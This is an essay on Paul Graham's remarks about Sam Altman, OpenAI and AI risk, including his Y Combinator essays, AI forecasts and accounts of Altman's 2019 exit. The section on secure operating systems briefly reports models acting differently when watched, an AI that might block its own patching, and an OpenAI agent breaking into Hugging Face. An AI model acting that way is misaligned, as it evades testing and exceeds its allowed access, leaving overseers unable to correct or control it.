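# Paul Graham's public remarks on AI risk, OpenAI and Sam Altman

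## Paul Graham, Y Combinator and his promotion of Sam Altman

Paul Graham (born 1964) is a British-American programmer, essayist and investor. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Harvard, studied painting in Providence and Florence, and wrote two books on the programming language Lisp. In the mid-1990s he and his friend Robert Morris started Viaweb, which let shopkeepers build online stores. Yahoo bought it in 1998 for stock worth about $49 million. Graham is best known for the essays on his personal website and for Y Combinator (YC), the startup accelerator he founded in 2005 with Morris, Trevor Blackwell and Jessica Livingston, whom he later married.

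Paul Graham's place in the history of artificial intelligence comes mostly from his decision in 2014 to hand Y Combinator to Sam Altman. The next year Altman co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and he now runs it.

### How Y Combinator works

An accelerator gives very young companies a little money, a lot of advice and introductions to investors in return for a small share of each company. According to Graham's 2021 essay *What I Worked On*, YC arrived at its version partly through ignorance. YC's founders had no experience as investors, so they practised on a group of startups over one summer. They received 225 applications, interviewed about 20 groups and funded eight. Each startup founder got $6,000, and a typical pair gave up 6% of their company for $12,000. The group format suited everyone, and YC kept it, funding a new batch twice a year and working closely with the startups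 for three months before a Demo Day, when their founders pitch to investors.

YC's share is so small that it can advise a company but not give it orders. Altman said of the job, "At best you can govern," in an interview reported in Fortune (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*).

Graham's opinion of founders carries weight in Silicon Valley partly because he has dealt with so many of them. Fortune (2014) reported that YC had funded 632 startups by the time he stepped down, including Dropbox, Airbnb and the payments company Stripe. Another reason is that he had to judge mainly the founders themselves, since companies that apply to YC often have no product or sales figures. "Oh, it's all the people," Graham told the economist Tyler Cowen in July 2023 on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Graham's essays also brought in many of the applicants,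 so when he praised a founder in print, he was addressing people who hoped to become founders themselves.

Graham was also praising his own investments. When he wrote the essays below, YC owned part of Altman's company, which Graham made no secret of.

### Altman in the essays, 2008 to 2010

Altman was in Y Combinator's first batch, in the summer of 2005. He was a nineteen-year-old Stanford student, and his startup, Loopt, was a phone service that showed people where their friends were. Graham has said that he only gradually saw that some founders were a big deal, but that with Altman it took about a minute. He remembers thinking that this must be what Bill Gates was like at nineteen. He told this story in March 2026 on the podcast that Livingston co-hosts, in The Social Radars' *Paul Graham, Founder, Y Combinator* (2026). That was more than twenty years after they met, but his account fits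 what he wrote in the years just after their meeting.

In the most quoted of those remarks, Graham (2008) wrote that you could parachute Altman onto an island full of cannibals, come back in five years "and he'd be the king." *A Fundraising Survival Guide*, the August 2008 essay in which the remark appears, advised founders to look as though they could manage without investors, because that is what investors like most. Founders usually do this by keeping costs so low that the company's revenue pays their rent. Graham used Altman as an example of someone who didn't need to do this. Loopt was not profitable, but Altman had convinced investors that he would succeed with or without them.

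The line is about how a founder looks to an investor, though out of context it sounds like a comment on Altman's appetite for power. Graham had just named toughness, adaptability and determination as the qualities that predict success, and he added a talent for making deals, which he said he lacked.

The following April the magazine Inc. asked him for the five most interesting startup founders of the past thirty years. In *Five Founders*, Graham (2009) chose the people who had most influenced him: Steve Jobs, the chip executive T. J. Rodgers, Google's Larry Page and Sergey Brin (counted as one), the Gmail author Paul Buchheit, and Altman, who was in his early twenties and had no comparable success. Graham admitted that he was not supposed to name anyone YC had funded, but joked that Altman "can't be stopped by such flimsy rules." He wrote that when he advised startups on design, he asked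 what Jobs would do, and on "questions of strategy or ambition" he asked, "What would Sama do?", using Altman's online name. Meeting Altman had taught him that a few people have "such force of will that they're going to get whatever they want."

*What We Look for in Founders* (Graham, October 2010) lists five qualities: determination, flexibility, imagination, naughtiness and friendship. Altman appears under naughtiness. Graham writes that good founders have "a piratical gleam in their eye". They care about getting the big moral questions right but not about observing proprieties, and they enjoy breaking rules, "but not rules that matter." YC had asked Altman what question on its application form would help it find more people like him. He suggested asking applicants about a time they had beaten some system to their own advantage, and this became one of the questions YC paid most attention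 to.

None of the three essays praises Altman for honesty or caution. Readers wouldn't normally look for either in a fundraising guide, and Graham did think that successful founders were usually good people. Still, the qualities the essays credit Altman with are fairly consistent: force of will, deal-making and strategic sense. These affect whether a person will get what he wants, but they don't show what he wants or whether he will be honest with people along the way. The fundraising guide does recommend caution, advising founders to take a reasonable offer when they get one, but it uses Altman to illustrate a different point.

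### The handover of 2014

In 2012, during flights to Oregon to visit his ill mother, Graham decided to leave YC. Two years earlier, Morris had advised him to make sure that YC wasn't the last cool thing he did. Graham asked Livingston whether she wanted to be president, but she did not. The four founders then agreed on what Graham calls "a complete changing of the guard", in which they would give up control and Altman could reorganise the firm if he accepted the presidency.

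Altman refused at first because, by Graham's account, he wanted to start a company to build nuclear reactors. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said he had also been reluctant to join YC at all after he sold Loopt. He was unhappy with how the startup had gone, didn't think of himself as an investor, and was "proud not to be an investor." Both accounts could easily be true. Graham kept asking, and Altman agreed in October 2013.

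The public announcement followed on 21 February 2014, in *Sam Altman for President* (Graham, 2014). Graham argued that startups were about to become far more common, that YC would have to grow with them, and that Altman was the best person to grow it, not Graham himself. He described Altman as one of the smartest people he knew, as someone who understood startups perhaps better than he did, and as the person he consulted for a second opinion on hard problems. He also called Altman one of the rare people who are "both fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent."

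In that last phrase, Graham goes beyond his earlier essays by crediting Altman himself with a moral quality. But a benevolent person can still mislead people. Graham also gives no example of Altman's benevolence in the announcement, though he had been giving examples of Altman's effectiveness for years. And he recommends benevolence partly because he considers it essential in early-stage investing.

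Later that year, on the television programme Studio 1.0 (2014), Graham was asked about people who said Altman was not cut out to be him. He said this was a good thing, because he himself "was not cut out to run something as big as Y Combinator."

Twelve years later, Graham explained his reasoning more frankly on The Social Radars. He said he had thought that Altman gets whatever he wants in life, so if Altman could succeed only by making YC succeed, YC could not fail. He also said he had not weighed a list of candidates.

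The argument depends on the word "only". Graham was relying on Altman's ambition, which he assumed the job would direct toward YC, rather than on Altman caring about YC for its own sake. The job did this for a while, but then Altman took up other projects, including research on a universal basic income, plans for building cities, and OpenAI. Graham now says his mistake was not requiring Altman to work only on YC.

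When someone on the podcast suggested that Altman might not have accepted that, Graham disagreed, saying Altman thought up his other schemes only after taking over. I find this hard to reconcile with Graham's own earlier account, in which Altman turned the job down because of the reactors.

Graham's regret that he did not constrain Altman is also odd, because he usually argues for giving founders a free hand. In *Paul Graham and the Cult of the Founder*, the critic Dave Karpf described the mood of one of Graham's later essays as "sheer outrage that professional managers might constrain the vision and ambition of founders."

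### What Graham thinks he can judge

In the 2023 interview, Cowen asked what Graham had seen in the young Altman besides determination, and suggested that Altman was not really a technical person. Graham disagreed, saying that Altman had studied computer science and knew how to program, even if he was now a manager. Altman, he said, was "a technical guy who also is very formidable, and that's a good combination."

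Calling Altman "formidable" repeats the point of Graham's cannibal island remark. The claim about technical skill is newer, and Graham offered little evidence for it. Altman left Stanford after two years, and Graham named no program or research of Altman's. When Cowen replied that programming was not why Altman's ventures had succeeded, Graham agreed. So the exchange supports only the modest claim that Altman can follow technical work. Graham also said he didn't really know what it was like inside OpenAI, so his good opinion of Altman did not rest on watching him run the company.

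In the same Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen asked Graham in which areas of judging talent Livingston was better than he was. "Practically everything to do with people," Graham answered. He said his own strength was telling whether applicants understood their idea or had only "a reading-the-newspaper level of understanding." He could also judge determination, he said, though not from how applicants behaved in the room, because everyone acts determined in an interview. Instead, he asked for stories about things that had gone wrong and listened for what the applicants had done next.

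Livingston was responsible for judging applicants' character. In *Jessica Livingston*, Graham (2015) credited her with "x-ray vision for character". He wrote that in interviews he, Morris and Blackwell asked technical questions while she mostly watched, and that the three men then asked for her verdict. He also wrote that YC turned down founders whose character it doubted, even when it expected them to succeed.

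If so, Altman's place in the first batch is some evidence about his character, and so is the 2014 announcement, which presented the choice of him as Livingston's view as well as Graham's. This evidence is better than anything in the essays on fundraising, but it is indirect. The 2005 batch was the first that any of them had picked, and Altman was nineteen.

Graham also claimed more broadly in the 2015 essay that "the most successful founders are almost all good," and that bad ones tend to sell early if they succeed at all. He gave no figures. Anyone who believes this will be tempted to treat a founder's success as a sign of good character. By that standard, Altman would look more trustworthy as OpenAI grew, whatever he had done.

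### OpenAI's beginnings inside Altman's presidency

Altman was still president of YC when he, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes the laboratory's mission as building general-purpose AI "that benefits all humanity." A nonprofit has no shareholders and relies on donations, and its board is responsible for the mission rather than for investment returns.

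Graham had close ties to OpenAI from the start. Altman, his chosen successor at YC, was one of its founders. Its early backers included YC Research, a nonprofit research arm that Altman had set up at YC, and Graham's wife, Livingston, who gave her own money.

Some people suspect that Altman was "pulling a fast one" by starting OpenAI as a nonprofit, collecting donations and goodwill for what he meant to turn into a business. Graham and Livingston discussed this suspicion on The Social Radars, whose automatic transcript does not mark which of them is speaking. They said the nonprofit form has been a disaster for Altman. They argued that he was the best fundraiser in the world and could easily have raised the money for an ordinary company, so he must have chosen a nonprofit because nobody in 2015 knew that AI would be worth spending so much on.

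This is a pretty good reply to the charge of a long-planned trick, since people do not usually plan to make their own lives harder. It is weaker as an explanation of why Altman chose a nonprofit, because it treats the nonprofit purely as a way to fund the work. A nonprofit is also a promise about whom the work is for, which can attract researchers and public trust that a company would struggle to attract with money. Altman could have expected AI to stay cheap and also wanted those researchers and that trust.

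Training large AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, and OpenAI came to need more money than donors would give. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive. The subsidiary could take money from investors, who could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and YC came to hold a stake in it. The nonprofit's board stayed in control and could dismiss Altman, and it did not answer to the investors. Altman still defends what he calls OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure," arguing, as Sataua reported, that the company must be able to make decisions against its shareholders' interests.

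The announcement also left Altman publicly leading both YC and OpenAI. By May he had stopped leading YC, and he wrote on its blog that he was excited to focus on OpenAI "more fully" (Altman, 2019).

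## What Graham has said about AI progress and its dangers

Graham had a low opinion of AI for years before he came to think highly of it. At Cornell in the mid-1980s he wrote his own version of SHRDLU, a famous program that carried out typed commands about a toy world of blocks. Cornell let him put whatever subject he liked on his degree, and he chose "Artificial Intelligence." The diploma included the quotation marks, which dismayed him then but which he now finds "amusingly accurate." Graham writes in *What I Worked On* that in his first year of graduate school at Harvard he realised that the AI of the day "was a hoax."

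He meant the kind of AI in which programmers wrote software that turned a sentence like "the dog is sitting on the chair" into a formal statement and added it to a list of known facts. Graham concluded that such programs could handle a small, orderly part of English, but that teaching them more words would never enable them to handle the rest. This was a good judgment, since the systems that eventually learned to handle ordinary language used a different approach.

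### Large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn language from enormous amounts of text rather than from concepts that people write out for them. So Graham could admire them without taking back anything he had concluded at Harvard.

In July 2023, Graham told Tyler Cowen that some AI-generated pictures would have impressed him if a person had made them. He was more doubtful about AI systems teaching each other. Cowen suggested that one AI could write Lisp code for others to train on, with the results improving each round. Graham replied that researchers had tried training an AI on the output of AIs and that "it converges on crap," according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript. He allowed that someone might find a solution. To a large extent people have, and developers now routinely train models on AI-written text and code, usually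 after checking or filtering it.

In August 2023 Graham wrote on X that AI was "the exact opposite of a solution in search of a problem." Mollman (2023) reported in *Paul Graham calls A.I. 'the exact opposite of a solution…'* that he based this on the startups then at Y Combinator. Many of their founders were specialists who had used AI on problems that people in their fields had long known about but never quite been able to solve. He argued that this was why so many AI startups had appeared at once, and that they weren't a fad. He gave no examples in the post, but when someone replied that supply chains badly needed this, he said he had met two startups that day that were working on it.

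OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had given the opposite account of the same technology a few months earlier. He said that you are supposed to start with a problem, but OpenAI had started with a technology and spent months listing things to do with it. Both men could be right, since people in other trades knew uses for the models that OpenAI did not. However, Graham was relying on founders who were still building their companies and did not yet know whether customers, such as procurement departments, would agree that AI had solved their old problems.

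In 2025 he also denied that AI was a bubble. The startups he met only partly support this. They are evidence that AI is useful, but a bubble depends on price, and investors can overpay for something very useful, as they did for British railways in the 1840s.

Graham's comparison of language models to beam engines is also about usefulness. Beam engines were the huge early steam engines that pumped water out of mines. In a post that Aigazine quotes without a date, he wrote that they "couldn't do everything either" but were enough to set off the Industrial Revolution, and that AI now has so much momentum that the gaps in today's models won't matter. The comparison is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because mine owners had been running beam engines for more than half a century before James Watt improved them.

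In August 2026 Graham posted that insiders were the most surprised by AI models. This makes some sense, because people like Graham who had watched the old methods fail had more reason to be surprised than people who had only read for decades that thinking machines were on the way.

### Do people who understand AI worry more?

In 2023 Graham posted that AI differs from other technologies people worry about, such as nuclear power and vaccines, because the people who understand it well worry more than those who understand it poorly. Most people can't follow the technical arguments about AI risk, but they can see who is worried. If Graham is right, they should probably take fear of AI more seriously because it rises with knowledge, whereas they can reasonably discount a fear of vaccines that falls as people learn more. Graham, who has a financial interest in AI companies, had no obvious reason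 to exaggerate the danger.

This isn't true of worry in general. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it had found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 51% of the adults said they were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts.

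Someone can be delighted with AI at work and still think it might kill everyone later. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022 it asked them how likely advanced AI was to turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14%. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

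The Pew and AI Impacts results are consistent, because many experts are optimistic about AI and also think there is a small but serious chance that it ends in disaster. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But even if the true figure were much lower, it would still be strange for a profession to believe this about its own work.

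The comparable figure for everyone else is missing. In *Is this true?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about Graham's post, one commenter compared the researchers' 5% with a 2019 report in which 12% of Americans expected advanced AI to be extremely bad, and saw no great difference. But the 5% is the probability that a typical researcher gave, while the 12% is the share of people who picked the worst answer on a list. To test Graham's claim about extinction, a pollster would have to ask both groups for a probability, using the same words.

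Even a solid correlation would not show that understanding AI makes people worry. LessWrong's members had been discussing AI catastrophe for years before ChatGPT, and another commenter pointed out that some people went into machine learning because of what they had read there, so their worry came before their expertise. A third commenter had a colleague who found AI researchers more worried than other people, and asked him where he had met each group. If he knew the researchers from LessWrong and the others from his family, he would have found a difference regardless of what researchers as a whole believed. Statisticians call this kind of distortion collider bias.

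Jacob Tsimerman is a good recent example of worry coming first. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and at once announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill us all. In a few years Tsimerman will presumably understand AI very well and still be worried, but since he was worried to begin with, that will be almost no evidence about Graham's claim. Gowers would be a better test, because he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute without sharing his level of concern, saying he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

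Self-selection can't explain all of the worry about AI, though one person in the LessWrong thread thought that the worried people and the forum's readers were the same. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton and Bengio were working on neural networks long before LessWrong existed, as was Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them and thinks the fear is misplaced. Hinton has put the risk at 10% over twenty years and, another time, at more than 50%, so his knowledge of neural networks does not seem to be enough to settle the number.

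*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, is a better example for Graham's argument because the researcher understood AI before worrying about it. After more than fifteen years in the field, the researcher had expected language models to mature into a limited, harmless technology, as earlier kinds of AI had, but became extremely concerned as they kept improving.

Some worried people also leave. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives," according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed, and puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more afraid of what some people will do to others with AI. Resignations like Coxon's, and the salaries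 of those who remain, should make the industry look calmer than what insiders know would justify. Recruits from LessWrong should have the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Graham's own post of August 2026 also weakens his argument a little. If insiders were the most surprised, then they have been poor forecasters despite knowing how the models worked. They may still be worth listening to, since they see each new model first.

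### The secure operating system

On 29 April 2023 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, posted that making safe AGI (AI that can do more or less anything a person can) is like writing a secure operating system. Both are hard to do, he wrote, and it is easy to convince yourself that you have succeeded. Graham brought up the comparison eleven weeks later, when Cowen asked him about regulation. He called it "absolutely true, and therefore frightening."

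Miles was warning about overconfidence, and Graham added an account of how operating systems become secure. He said a secure system ends up as a series of patches, each made in response to a successful attack. Nobody secures one by working out the principles on paper. People try that, but someone hacks the system, they patch the hole, and someone hacks it again. He thought the US tax code had developed the same way, as a series of responses to things that Mellon did, presumably the banker Andrew Mellon.

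If AI is like this, people will make it safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Graham stopped there, and that argument isn't very frightening, since operating systems have been through decades of break-ins and billions of people use them every day. To justify fear, Graham needs to add that an early AI failure could be so bad that nobody would be left who could fix anything. He may have thought this too obvious to mention, but it is what most of the disagreement about AI risk is about.

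Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, accepts the missing premise. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. "It would be hard for humanity to recover," he said. He also argued that people might have very little chance of controlling such a system even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. Unlike a hacked operating system, an AI of this kind might stop its owner from installing the next patch.

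Patching also requires someone to notice the hole. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* expresses the fear that this is becoming impossible, because models are increasingly aware of when people are watching them, so tests reveal less and less about how they would behave if nobody could control them. If an operating system behaved perfectly whenever anyone looked for holes, its programmer would find nothing to patch and would think it was secure.

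Gyges thinks, in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), that the usual practice of fixing problems as they appear is working. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Firms then started monitoring their AI more closely, and Gyges counts no big incident since. He adds that people provide the electricity, hardware and constant maintenance an AI needs, and can turn it off.

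The July incident is fair evidence that the cycle Graham described can work for AI when the damage is limited. But four months is a short time, and the fear is about a system that people can no longer turn off. Gyges agrees that an AI able to obtain its own power and parts would be worrying, but thinks we are nowhere close to one. So he and Christiano disagree mainly about how soon AI could become that capable, and Graham's comparison doesn't help with that.

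Graham was also not quite right about operating systems, because some people do secure them more or less at a table with a piece of paper. In formal verification, programmers write in mathematical language exactly what software must do, then prove that the code does it on every input the proof covers. In 2009, a team did this for seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. The work took about 20 person-years, and for a long time few others could afford anything similar.

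That is changing because language models can now write such proofs, which a computer then checks. Graham's 2023 remark was a fair description of nearly all software at the time, but it may not remain one for much longer.

Formal proof helps less with AI than one might hope, because a proof covers only what its specification mentions. A logician can write down the rule "No program may read another program's memory without permission." Nobody has defined AI safety that precisely, and people don't agree on what it means even in ordinary language. A trained model is also a huge collection of numbers that no programmer chose one by one, so there is no line of code to check against an intention. The engineers behind seL4 escaped endless patching because they could say precisely what they wanted. AI developers can't do that yet, so Graham's comparison holds up fairly well even though his premise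 was too sweeping.

Verified software could still make it harder to break into or out of the computers on which AI runs. Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft, which verified software would help them do.

### Regulation

Graham moved from AI safety to AI regulation as if they were the same problem. "Whatever the regulations are, they'll be wrong," he told Cowen. He said they would be too strict in some ways and have "huge holes in others." He said he had no idea what AI regulation should look like and could not work it out in a day. When Cowen suggested that he knew as much as anyone, Graham said this was not true.

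Graham is very likely right that the rules will be wrong in both directions. But so is the tax code, his own example, and the government still collects taxes. Deciding whether to regulate AI requires knowing which kind of mistake does more harm.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. She adds that badly drawn rules very often just slow development down by accident, which is the less harmful error. She also doesn't expect a halt to last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about such a promising technology. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats Graham's prediction as a reason to do nothing. It is weaker when rules miss the dangerous cases altogether, because such rules can leave everyone believing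 that someone has dealt with the problem.

Graham did not say which mistake he thought was worse. When Cowen asked why people in Silicon Valley with similar backgrounds had come to disagree so sharply about AI, Graham said it probably depended on whether they chose to focus on its benefits or its dangers, because anyone who looked for either would find real ones. He expected results that were both "unimaginably good and unimaginably bad." He joked that this sounded like a recipe for oscillation, then said the oscillation was itself worrying.

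Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys hold a similar mixture of views, and it is a reasonable one. But good results from AI would not prevent a later catastrophe, and extinction would end the good results too. That is a reason to care more about the dangers than an even-handed description suggests, and Graham did not discuss it.

The following year, long after Graham had stopped running Y Combinator, the firm wrote an open letter against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of AI models. More than 140 technology companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, published a letter complaining of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and the investment firm a16z (Fortune, 2024). The governor vetoed the bill that September. Graham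 seems to have made no public comment on the bill, so the firm's letter doesn't show what he thought of it.

Since 2023, Graham has said very little about extinction, pausing AI development or particular laws. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him an undated remark that the difficulty of predicting AI is both interesting and frightening, and that he can tell his children only that the changes will be huge.

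### Writing and thinking

Graham is much more definite about what AI will do to writing. Graham (2024) wrote in *Writes and Write-Nots* that he was usually reluctant to make predictions about technology, but felt fairly confident that in a couple of decades few people would be able to write. He argues that writing well is hard because it requires clear thinking. Many jobs require it, so until recently people had to learn unless they could pay a ghostwriter or get away with plagiarism. AI has removed nearly all of that pressure. He expects passable writers to disappear, leaving only good writers and people who can't write.

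He minds this because he believes that some kinds of thinking can be done only in writing. He compares clear thinking to physical strength. Most people were once strong because of their work, but now the strong are those who choose to exercise. He expects that, in the same way, only people who choose to think clearly will do so.

Mind Matters' *To think or think not. Tech pioneer worries about the AI future* objects that people thought clearly before most of them could write. That is true, but it rebuts only the broader claim that all thinking needs writing. Graham's claim is narrower, and he may well be right about offices where people used to work out their plans by drafting them. His forecast is less well supported, because it assumes that schools and employers will stop making people write unaided, and they could keep requiring it.

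By May 2026, many founders were sending Graham emails in a "hard-hitting journalistic style," he wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. He knew that AI had written them because no founder used to write like that. He said he had never knowingly finished reading an AI-written email signed by a person. "It feels like being lied to," he wrote. It also made him think less of the sender, who either couldn't write well without help or felt they couldn't.

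Some readers accused him of cognitive dissonance, since a month earlier he had called AI the "biggest opportunity for would-be startup founders." He replied that founders were supposed to use AI, "but in the right way." Landymore, in *Tech CEOs Have a Problem*, finds this evasive because writing is what language models do, so if people shouldn't use them to write, the remaining uses must be niche. But they also write code, which is not a niche use. Nobody reads a program to find out what its author is like, whereas Graham reads founders' emails partly for that purpose. He has always picked startups by whether the founders understood their own idea, so it's a nuisance to him when a fluent email hides that they don't.

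His confidence that he can spot AI writing is harder to defend. In April 2024 he suggested that the word "delve," which ChatGPT was then using often, was a sign of bad writing. Nigerians on Twitter objected, because the word is ordinary in Nigerian formal English. Willison passed on the journalist Alex Hern's theory that ChatGPT may use the word so much because AI companies often hire people in countries like Nigeria to rate their models' answers, and the raters may have taught the models their own vocabulary. If so, a reader who throws away emails that sound like AI will sometimes throw away emails that Nigerian founders wrote themselves.

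## Why Altman left Y Combinator, by Graham's account and by others'

Graham has mostly made one-off comments about AI risk, but he has returned several times to why Sam Altman left Y Combinator, and he is one of the few people who know. The reason matters because Altman now runs OpenAI. It would be serious evidence about him if Graham and Livingston pushed him out because they couldn't trust him, but hardly any evidence about his honesty if they only asked him to choose between two jobs.

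### The dated record

On 8 March 2019, YC announced that Altman was stepping down as president after five years. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that he would spend more time on AI and remain chairman. In the announcement, which Modgil quoted in *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*, YC wrote that "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC" and that he had passed his operational duties to other partners but would still share responsibility for YC's long-term success.

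On 20 May, Altman announced on YC's blog that Geoff Ralston, a partner there for eight years, was taking over as president. He said he would "remain an advisor to YC" and didn't mention being chairman.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe what happened to the chairman title in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes at length. They write that after a few months YC edited its post to say that Altman had "stepped away from any formal position at YC," and later deleted that phrase too. They also say the original chairman line appeared in an asterisked note to the May post. Reuters had reported the title in March, so they may have confused two posts, but this doesn't affect their main point.

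Altman probably never actually became chairman. According to the copy of Wikipedia's *Sam Altman* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, YC's partners never approved the appointment, and Altman and YC ended their relationship in early 2020. A copied encyclopedia entry is weak evidence, but YC's edits to its own post also suggest that he was never chairman.

Even so, the title appeared again in 2021, when Altman was helping to lead AltC Acquisition, a shell company that raised $450 million to buy another business. Renaissance Capital's *Klein and Altman's SPAC AltC Acquisition prices upsized $450 million IPO* (2021) described him as "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator," and AltC's prospectus listed him as the current chairman of YC's board. Farrow and Marantz mention a securities filing from that year with the same claim. Altman told them he hadn't known about it until much later. This could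 be true, since lawyers often copy old biographies into new documents. But he was at best careless, because executives are supposed to check their own biographies in a prospectus.

### The accounts in order of publication

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back, The Washington Post first reported that Graham had dismissed him from Y Combinator. Gulf News also ran the story, as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Three people told the Post that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco in 2019 to give Altman "the boot", because he was concerned that Altman put his own interests ahead of YC's. Two of them and one other person said Altman was known for neglecting his official duties and for frequent absences that annoyed his peers and some of the startups he was meant to help. His biggest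 interest outside YC was OpenAI.

The Post also reported that Altman had invested personally in startups he found through YC, using a fund he had set up with his brother Jack. Other founders did the same until YC restricted the practice. Gulf News describes Altman's investing as a concern unrelated to his dismissal. Graham did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2023 that Altman's growing focus on OpenAI had angered longtime YC partners, who began losing faith in him as a leader. YC's leaders then asked him to resign. "If anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me," Graham told the newspaper, adding that "fired" was the wrong word "because he agreed immediately."

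In May 2024 the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner discussed Altman's record in an interview, and the claim that YC had fired him began to circulate again. Graham responded on X on 30 May. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive. At that point, Graham wrote, "we (specifically Jessica)" told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, YC should find someone else to run it, and he agreed. Graham said they didn't want Altman to leave, "just to choose one or the other", and would have been just as happy if he had found another chief executive for OpenAI and worked full-time on YC.

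Farrow and Marantz give a different account. By 2018, they write, several YC partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. Graham and Livingston then apparently had a frank conversation with Altman. Afterwards, Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice, while Altman told some partners that he would give up the presidency and become chairman. Graham told The New Yorker that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone, and that "All we could do was apply moral pressure." Farrow and Marantz report that in private he was unambiguous that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and that he once told YC colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

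Altman has consistently denied, including in recent depositions, that YC fired him. He also told The New Yorker that he had not resisted leaving.

Graham replied on X within days, and Daring Fireball reproduces his posts. He denied that he and Livingston had "removed" Altman because partners distrusted him, and said he was insisting on this not to defend Altman but "because it's so annoying to read false accounts of my own actions." He also gave his own version of the remark about lying. After Altman resigned, Graham wrote, a YC partner said that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham answered that Altman had assured the founders that nobody was unhappy, so he was "either out of touch or lying to us."

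Graham added that every YC president tends to tell YC's founders that the partners are happy, because saying otherwise would mean admitting to doing a bad job. Altman's successor had said so too, and was also mistaken. Graham said he and Livingston have since learned to ask the partners themselves.

| Account | Who acted | What Altman faced | Distrust as a cause | When Graham heard complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
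| Washington Post, November 2023 | Graham | Dismissal | Yes, over self-interest and absence | Before he confronted Altman, by implication |
| Wall Street Journal, December 2023 | YC's leaders; Graham names Livingston | A request to resign | Partners were losing faith in him | Not stated |
| Graham, May 2024 | Mainly Livingston | A choice between YC and OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New Yorker, April 2026 | Graham and Livingston, after partners complained | Pressure to leave | Yes | By 2018 |
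| Graham, April 2026 | Nobody "removed" Altman | The choice he described in 2024 | No | In a conversation after the resignation |
| Altman | Not stated | No firing, and he did not resist | Not stated | Not stated |

The first column matters least because Graham and Livingston are married and founded YC together. Both could have spoken to Altman, and sources who heard about it later might name either one. Graham could also have flown to San Francisco for a conversation in which Livingston delivered the message, though his May 2024 statement doesn't mention a flight.

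### Was it a firing?

The same question came up on LessWrong, under a post that went through Toner's interview claim by claim. Some commenters thought Graham was playing with words. One wrote, "Agreeing to be fired is still being fired." Another described the choice as an ultimatum: Altman could step down from OpenAI or lose the presidency of YC, and he lost the presidency because he did not step down.

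The first commenter is right that Graham's 2023 argument fails. How quickly Altman agreed doesn't affect whether he was fired. A manager who tells an employee to clear his desk has fired him, even if the employee says "fine."

Graham's 2024 argument is much better, because in it he says that Altman could have stayed. Suppose a hospital tells a surgeon she can't go on running a private clinic during working hours, and she leaves to run the clinic. The hospital has given her an ultimatum, but most people would say she quit, even if she would have preferred to keep both jobs.

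This holds only if the hospital would really have let her stay. If its directors wanted her gone, and mentioned the clinic because they knew she would never give it up, then it is reasonable to say they fired her. So someone can be given an ultimatum without being fired, but whether that was true of Altman depends on what Graham and Livingston would have done if he had chosen YC, which nobody else can check directly.

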